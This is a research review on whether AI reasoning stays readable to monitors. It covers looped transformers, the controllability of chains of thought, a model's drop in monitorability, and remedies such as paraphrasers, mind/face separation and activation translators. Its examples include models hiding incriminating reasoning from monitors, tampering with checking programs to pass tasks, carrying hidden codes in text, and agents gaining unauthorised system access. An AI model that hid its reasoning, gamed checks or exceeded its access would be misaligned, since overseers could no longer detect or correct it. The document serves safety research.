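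Lower perplexity and some architectural changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, and a model that can skip or disguise its written reasoning may not do so. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is less hopeful than the result of OpenAI's two earlier training runs, in which reinforcement learning left monitorability mostly unchanged. The findings are compatible because each of those runs followed a single model through one stage of training and couldn't show what happens when the base model improves.

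### Running the same layers again

A developer can also increase the work done per token by building a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth.

Raschka describes an open example with 3.5 billion parameters, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has eight transformer layers, or blocks. Two blocks come first, four form a shared stack that the model repeats, and two come last. To produce one token, the model works as follows:

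1. The first two blocks turn the input text into vectors e.
2. A learned linear layer W combines e with the current state s, which is the output of the previous loop.
3. The four shared blocks process the result and produce a new state.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of loops.
5. The last two blocks turn the final state into a probability for every possible next token.

In symbols, each loop computes

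sᵢ = shared(W[e, sᵢ₋₁]).

Because the model receives e again in every loop, it doesn't have to preserve the question in its changing state. With r loops, the activations pass through 2 + 4r + 2 blocks, which is 36 at 8 loops, 132 at 32 and 260 at 64, but the model only has the weights of eight blocks.

Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so users can choose how many loops the finished model runs. The model can also stop automatically when the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after a loop is small enough. For example, it continues if a loop raises the probability of "408" from 0.60 to 0.90, but if the rise is only from 0.900 to 0.901, another loop would probably change little.

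Performance on a test of common-sense sentence completion levelled off after about eight loops, but performance on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops. Raschka also describes experiments in which looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics. So loops mainly add sequential computation, which written reasoning also adds.

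A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and each token still passes through a fixed number of blocks, whereas in Coconut the unreadable chain grows with every latent step. Running two loops instead of one doubles the model's depth, and running 64 allows far more computation between one written word and the next.

It is less clear that models with more internal computation actually write less. The closest evidence Raschka discusses comes from a different design, which feeds the last vector of each forward pass into the next pass along with the written token. With this design, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to math problems without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the solutions as much.

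Developers may choose looping simply to save training compute. *SMELT* (2026), as summarised by Raschka, estimated that looped models needed 7–18% less training compute to predict text as well as models without looping, using the same compute per token. With a fixed compute budget, a developer would therefore get lower perplexity by looping, so it is hard to separate the effects of the architecture from those of better prediction.

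### Can a model control what it writes?

A model that doesn't need its written reasoning to reach an answer can write something else in its place. OpenAI built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, to measure how well models can do this. Each task combines an ordinary test problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain relevant words. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

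OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, reports controllability scores, which measure how well models follow instructions about their reasoning, of between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. Scores also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

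Astra scored far higher on controllability six months later, although these results had suggested that further training would keep it low. OpenAI found that Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight kinds of instruction. In AISI's test, Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%.

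OpenAI compared traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control. If a model has a 99% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, it has an 82% chance of following it throughout 20 sentences but only a 13% chance throughout 200. Astra usually writes less than Sol, so comparing all their traces would have favoured Astra for that reason alone. Matching by length also introduces a bias, because a 1,000-token trace from Astra probably belongs to a harder problem than one from Sol. But harder problems should, if anything, make the instruction harder for Astra to follow, so this bias can't easily explain the gap.

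A model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought (controllability) depends partly on what it can do without one. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name the official known by a certain nickname while thinking about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. It could do this because recalling a name takes no written steps. On a problem that needs written steps, a model that fills its reasoning with unrelated text should fail. Instructions about letter case are different, because a model can follow them while still writing out all its steps.

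The March trend did not continue, possibly because leading models are trained on many kinds of task. The sharp fall in controllability during reinforcement learning came from a small model trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about its wording. A leading model is also trained to follow instructions, and may carry that skill over into its reasoning. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, although they don't establish that this happened in Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had long scored much higher than OpenAI's, and suggests as a possible reason that Anthropic had accidentally graded their reasoning during training.

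### What changed in GPT-6 Astra

Astra's system card attributes most of its decline in monitorability to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra seemed to need written reasoning less and to be less inclined to write it. At medium reasoning effort, it wrote substantially less than Sol, and more of its traces were very short or empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, most of the difference in monitorability disappeared. The main problem is therefore that Astra writes down less of its reasoning, not that it uses a private language.

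Some of the decline remained even in longer traces. In a few tests, including one on health questions, Astra's reasoning was still somewhat less open or harder to understand. AISI found its style more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, though people could generally follow it. Compared with Sol, monitors did better when they saw only Astra's actions and answers, but generally did worse when they saw everything, including its reasoning.

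The trend may not be specific to Astra. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) draws on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### The dispute over the cause

The news that Astra used loops caused alarm, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if the news was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Hashim notes that he didn't deny the model used recurrence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

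Pachocki's figure rules out the most extreme worry, a model that runs hundreds of loops before each word. But Sheffield and colleagues noted that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it. No one knows how much extra depth it takes to extend the horizon from four minutes to thirty, because the horizon measures human time rather than steps of computation.

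OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline to capability. Tomek Korbak, then at the company, said it came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. Pachocki likewise said reliance on written reasoning was becoming riskier for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Wang and colleagues later found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without text, but this doesn't contradict the researchers' explanation. Loops could have contributed to Astra's decline even if most of it would have happened without them.

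*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of the decline but argues that something else must have changed too. The post estimates that Astra's general abilities would predict a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but the horizon is about 30 minutes. It also cites the reversal of the March trend in controllability, and the fact that monitorability fell most where a model's reasoning could be used against it. It suggests two possible causes, recurrent depth and pretraining data that may now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. The customer-support experiment gives some support to the pretraining explanation, because invented documents about a monitor were enough to make a model less open.

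The size of the jump is the strongest of these arguments, although it rests on an informal forecast and a measurement that contamination may have inflated. The pattern across tests is weaker evidence. A model with something to hide would produce it, but so would a more capable model if those tests happened to need less written reasoning than the others. *Astra is hard to monitor* concedes that capability alone could explain the pattern.

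Whether Astra lies on the existing trend depends on how researchers fit the trend. Suppose three models, each better at predicting text than the last by the same amount, have horizons of 1, 2 and 4 minutes. The pattern suggests 8 minutes for a fourth model, so a horizon of 32 minutes would be four times the prediction. If researchers include the fourth model when fitting the line, the prediction rises to about 21 minutes, and the same horizon is only 1.5 times as high.

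Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports that OpenAI included Astra in its fit of no-CoT capability against perplexity, which made Astra look normal. It also reports that draganover refitted the line without Astra and found the model about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend on one benchmark. Barlark is an AI-written news site with little human review, so its exact figures need checking. A gap that large would mean perplexity doesn't account for all of Astra's gain. It would not show that loops account for the rest, since new training data or contaminated test problems could also lift a model above the line.

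### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The cleanest experiment would be to train two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and stop when they predict text equally well. If the looped model had a longer no-CoT horizon, the loops would be doing more than improving text prediction. OpenAI could do this with models much smaller than Astra, though the effect might change with scale. In a model like Geiping's, researchers could keep the weights fixed, vary the number of loops, and see whether the written reasoning becomes shorter or leaves out more. This might not work for Astra if it was always trained with the same number of loops.

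Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training would help locate the change. If the base model already performed well without a chain of thought, that would suggest the cause was pretraining or architecture. If controllability rose mainly during reinforcement learning, the tasks and rewards at that stage would be the likelier cause. A developer could test the effect of documents about monitoring by pretraining two small models, one with those documents and one without, and comparing how openly they reason.

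Testing Astra on mathematics problems written after its training ended would show how much of the 30.9 minutes is real. Outside researchers can't easily run this test because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

Finally, researchers could compare harmless and incriminating reasoning on tasks that need the same number of written steps. If greater capability is the whole explanation, Astra should omit about the same amount of each. If it wrote out the harmless steps but omitted the incriminating ones, something in its training must have taught it to treat them differently.

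## Which proposals for preserving readability are worth their cost?

### Leave the reasoning unscored

The easiest way to protect written reasoning is to keep it out of the reward. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". This is the industry's own advice, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Forum. The idea is that a model gains nothing by omitting a plan to cheat from its reasoning if that reasoning isn't scored. Much of the evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, who found that by reading the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini, GPT-4o could catch it cheating on coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

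The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw reasoning, because an audience would pressure them to clean it up. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation either way, because users who see the reasoning can also report problems in it. They also warn that if the people who rate answers see the reasoning too, their reactions to it can influence a reward model that is given only the answers.

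Leaving reasoning unscored takes no extra computation, but it has drawbacks. Customers and outside researchers can't check reasoning they can't see, and developers lose some ways of fixing it, such as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language. Perhaps the most important loss is process supervision, which trains the reasoning steps themselves. The Forum and Korbak et al. both accept that it might make models safer, and that this could justify some loss of monitorability.

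Suppose a model attempts sabotage in 10 of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 80% of the attempts, so 2 go unnoticed. If process supervision cut the attempts to 1 and the detection rate to 50%, only 0.5 would go unnoticed on average. But if it only taught the model to hide its attempts, and the detection rate fell to 10%, 9 would go unnoticed. Detected attempts would fall from 8 to 0.5 in the first case and from 8 to 1 in the second, which look much alike to the developer. So a developer can't judge process supervision from the monitor's reports alone, and also needs tasks where the result shows what the model did.

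Rewards designed to make reasoning more informative have a similar problem. Anwar and colleagues want such training to improve even the least monitorable traces and preserve useful behaviour without making the model better at manipulating its reasoning, but they concede that no training objective can guarantee against manipulation. In the reinforcement learning version of *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu and colleagues give the highest reward when the answer shows the behaviour they are testing for and the reasoning openly explains why. On their deception tasks, a deceptive answer with an honest explanation gets the highest reward. That could teach a model to deceive more often as well as more openly, so a developer would have to track both.

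Leaving reasoning unscored is still the sensible default, mainly because the effects of scoring it are hard to undo. A developer can start scoring later, but after a coding model had learned to cheat undetected, retraining brought the monitor's detection rate back to only 37%. Leaving reasoning unscored does not address models that write less because they need less written reasoning, or pressure on the answer that also affects the reasoning.

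### Separate the reasoner from the writer

Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, has proposed a way to block that indirect pressure. One model, the "mind", does the reasoning, and another, the "face", reads that reasoning and writes the answer that users see. Developers can then train the face to write polished answers without changing the mind's weights.

*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* tested a simplified version with Qwen3-4B. In one task, the model had to work out which objects set off a detector, and it lost reward for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word could also disappear from its reasoning, even though the reasoning was not scored. In another task, the model could succeed only by tampering with a checking program or by reading the expected answer out of it. Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the visible output almost eliminated it from the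 reasoning, although the model still read the variable of that name. It typically wrote "answer" instead, so a person could still easily follow the reasoning.

With a separate mind and face, the word "detector" sometimes still appeared in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. This is probably because the shared reward still reinforces reasoning that leads to a better-scoring answer, even though the weights are separate. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus 0.5 if it contains the forbidden word. Reasoning that leads the face to use the word in a correct answer gets 0.5, while reasoning that leads to a correct answer without it gets 1. One of the researchers suggests training the mind on the task reward alone, so that both get 1.

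The two models together need at most twice the computation of one, and the unoptimised runs took about 30% longer. A smaller face model would reduce this overhead. Companies that use a second model to summarise raw reasoning for their users already have part of this setup.

Larger models may not need the separation. A model with 4 billion parameters may treat its reasoning and its answer as one piece of text, while a larger one may distinguish them, so less pressure spreads from the answer to the reasoning. But Redwood Research suspects that even Anthropic's models don't distinguish them strongly, and the separation adds little enough overhead to justify a test at scale. A bigger limitation is that the mind still trains on rewards for correct answers, so its language can drift like that of any other reasoning model. The captioner in the picture game kept its English because the reward never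 changed its weights.

### Paraphrase between steps

Kokotajlo's proposal can also include a third model, a paraphraser, which rewrites each stretch of reasoning before the model producing it continues. If that model marked urgent bugs by writing "the parser has a bug" instead of "there is a bug in the parser", a paraphraser that picked between the two at random would remove the hidden signal but keep the ordinary meaning.

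*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) tested paraphrasing against codes that the researchers had built, because it was hard to get models to develop their own. They wanted a paraphraser too weak to read a hidden message and reproduce it in the paraphrase. Under the right conditions, at most 3 bits per kilobyte got through. A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, so it could still carry up to 120 bits, enough for a 15-character password but not for a long hidden argument. A model trained against the paraphraser might find a better code.

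In *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, Fabien Roger looked for codes in a real model's written reasoning. He paraphrased 10,000 correct maths traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and trained its base model to imitate them. The resulting model was almost as accurate as the same base model trained on the original traces. If paraphrasing breaks a share s of any code and lowers accuracy by g, the code contributes roughly g/s to accuracy. Roger thought s was at least 20%, which limits the code's contribution to about 7 percentage points, compared with more than 50 for written reasoning as a whole.

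Training on paraphrases is easier than paraphrasing while the model works. In Roger's exploratory test, the second approach lowered performance, though splitting the reasoning into chunks may itself have been disruptive.

Paraphrasers may also fail to remove a code. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) tried six ways of hiding information in text, and a mild paraphraser failed to remove five of them. A more aggressive one weakened the codes but also damaged decision-relevant information in 12–24% of summaries. A drop in performance could therefore mean that the paraphraser destroyed a code or that it garbled the argument. Anthropic used Roger's method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats failure after paraphrasing as a sign of encoded reasoning, so the same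 ambiguity could affect its diagnosis.

A faithful paraphraser cannot remove a code that depends on meaning. In the picture game, agents gave "Mike has a hat" an extra private meaning, which any accurate rewording would have preserved. Training with a paraphraser would favour such codes, because they would still earn a reward after rewording. They are probably harder for a model to find by chance than a code based on word order, but nobody knows how much harder.

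Paraphrasing every step also means generating the whole trace a second time, and it can damage exact material such as equations. Occasional paraphrasing as a test takes little compute and can give a useful warning, but paraphrasing has not yet been shown to preserve performance as a permanent part of a working model.

### Choose the architecture, publish the scores and keep the checkpoints

Separation and paraphrasing both depend on the model writing its reasoning down. To keep models doing so, the Forum asks developers to prefer architectures that can't reason at length without writing, at least until interpretability tools offer similar insight. Developers who do this give up whatever the alternative would have saved, such as the 7–18% of training compute that one estimate attributes to looping. Choosing a smaller model that writes more also has a drawback, known as the monitorability tax.

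Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability results and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If a developer deploys a model whose new architecture lacks readable reasoning, its system card should explain the decision. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint.

OpenAI has followed the advice on publishing. Astra's system card has a chapter of about 27 pages on monitorability, with tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. But publishing a bad result didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the model. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the card reports both a substantial decline in monitorability and the company's first Critical rating. No developer appears to have announced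 going back to an earlier checkpoint to keep reasoning readable.

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint is more monitorable. If a model's monitorability is 0.70 after 2,000 steps of reward training and 0.60 after 3,000, the developer can give up the last 1,000 steps. But if a new base model starts at 0.60 because it needs fewer written steps, the developer can only go back to the previous generation. In their November study of the model lifecycle, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers called monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases but predicted that it would decline.

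It is also unclear how high a score should be. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms may be good enough if the system can easily generate another response, while an accurate one may fail against an adversary trying to evade it. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes a more concrete standard, under which the developer would have to show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its written reasoning and that monitors can detect any that the reasoning makes possible. Any rise in no-CoT capability, including Astra's large one, makes the first condition harder to show.

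Publishing is worth the effort even if a developer then releases the model. It costs little compared with a training run, and it gave outsiders evidence of Astra's decline that they couldn't easily have collected themselves.

### Could a shared rule hold?

So far, these proposals leave the decision to each developer. The Forum's advice applies "all else equal", which isn't the case when a change makes a model more capable. The Forum does suggest that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability that would make reasoning much less legible, but it doesn't say what to do about a large gain.

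Astra led some researchers to argue for a firmer norm. Hashim reports that some people see any weakening of monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because even a small step undermines the principle that companies should never sacrifice it for performance. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability can't come at the expense of scrutability. They start from the summer's incidents, including a multiday operation in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Constantin, Pachocki himself has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

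A toy example shows why warnings may not be enough. Two developers can each switch to a less readable design. A developer that switches alone takes 3 units of business from the other, but each switch adds risk that lowers both developers' payoffs by 2. If neither switches, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the other gets −3 − 2 = −5. If both do, the business gains cancel and each gets −4. Each developer does better by 1 if it switches, whatever the other does, so both switch and end up worse off than if neither had. A penalty of more than 1 would change this, but only if someone detects the switch. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

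Detection is a practical problem, since the first report that Astra used loops relied on an anonymous source. The European Union has some of the powers needed. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documentation from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures.

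The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to send the AI Office a safety and security report on their models. Constantin describes this as turning the reporting that Korbak and colleagues asked for into an official filing. However, the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can demonstrate compliance with the law in other ways. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one possible safety measure, alongside filtering training data and staging access to the model, so a signatory could apparently choose other measures instead.

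Martino Lena is mainly concerned that developers still partly set the definitions. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, so two companies could each report a monitorability score of 0.8 and mean quite different things. The article proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

A binding rule would also need a measurable quantity to limit. Regulators could calculate opaque serial depth from a model's architecture, but a model can become harder to monitor without getting much deeper, as Astra may have done. A minimum monitorability score would target the right outcome, but developers could train towards the test. For now, the most defensible rule is probably to require developers to report both measures under shared definitions, backed by inspections. Developers would still have an incentive to switch, but they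 would find it harder to hide.

### Let the channel go and translate it

If written reasoning keeps shrinking, overseers could translate the model's vectors instead. In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein studied agents that sent each other vectors while playing games. They had no dictionary to learn from, so they proposed that a vector and an English phrase mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same beliefs. Suppose a vector makes the second agent 90% sure that the bug is in the parser. If the word "parser" would make it 95% sure and "database" would make it 3% sure, "parser" is the better translation. Players who communicated through such translations earned almost as much reward as players who shared a language. But the games were small, so researchers could compare beliefs about a limited set of situations.

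Later researchers trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reviews this work, which includes LatentQA and activation oracles. For example, researchers might tell a model to talk like a pirate, record its activations, and train a second model to name the persona from them. They can only train on questions whose answers they already know, so the second model may be unreliable on thoughts that nobody knew to look for.

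Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, avoid the need for known answers with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²,

so the description has to contain what the reconstructor needs. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. Their NLAs reached 0.6–0.8.

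The descriptions have helped with real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

### Can anyone check the translation?

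Nobody can look up what an activation means, so researchers have to check translations indirectly. One way is to edit a translation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, its NLA translation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words in the translation with mouse words, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, typically producing a line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

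Researchers can also check claims about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one NLA, for a small Qwen model, on descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, over 99% of its claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an NLA that started on honest descriptions. A few true fragments may be enough for good reconstruction, since even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started on descriptions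 of only the end of the text reached 67%.

A text description can identify an activation without explaining it, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. It can also omit a great deal of the information in the activation. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which independently developed a similar method, found that linear probes always outperformed the text descriptions at classification.

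The descriptions can also drift, because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together in a signalling game that rewards success whether or not they use English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by starting both models on summaries in ordinary English and adding a KL penalty.

This has mostly worked so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction only slightly, which suggests little sign of a private code. But writing quality fell steadily during training, and in the Qwen experiment the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Training does remove some useless text. When researchers started an NLA on descriptions that all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and didn't help with reconstruction. A false detail that does help can survive.

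The model being translated changes too. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs explain almost as much variance on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model. This is encouraging for small updates, but the NLA that started on false descriptions also explained variance well, and long reward training could change a model much more than light fine-tuning does.

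*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the model so that its activations stay decodable, instead of relying on the translator to keep up with the model. It uses invented stories and marketplace scenes, so the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain. But scoring activations could create the same problems as scoring written reasoning. A model might keep the tested content easy to decode and carry other information elsewhere, much as models with concept bottlenecks can.

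Translation also takes a lot of compute. At up to 150 tokens per description, the limit in the Qwen experiment, translating every position in a 1,000-token trace at a single layer could take 150,000 tokens. Anthropic's researchers use NLAs to suggest hypotheses during audits, then test these by other methods, and this is a good use for NLAs now. But NLAs don't yet justify giving up readable reasoning, because the Forum's condition was that interpretability tools should offer similar insight, and about three quarters of the Opus NLA's claims about details were implausible.
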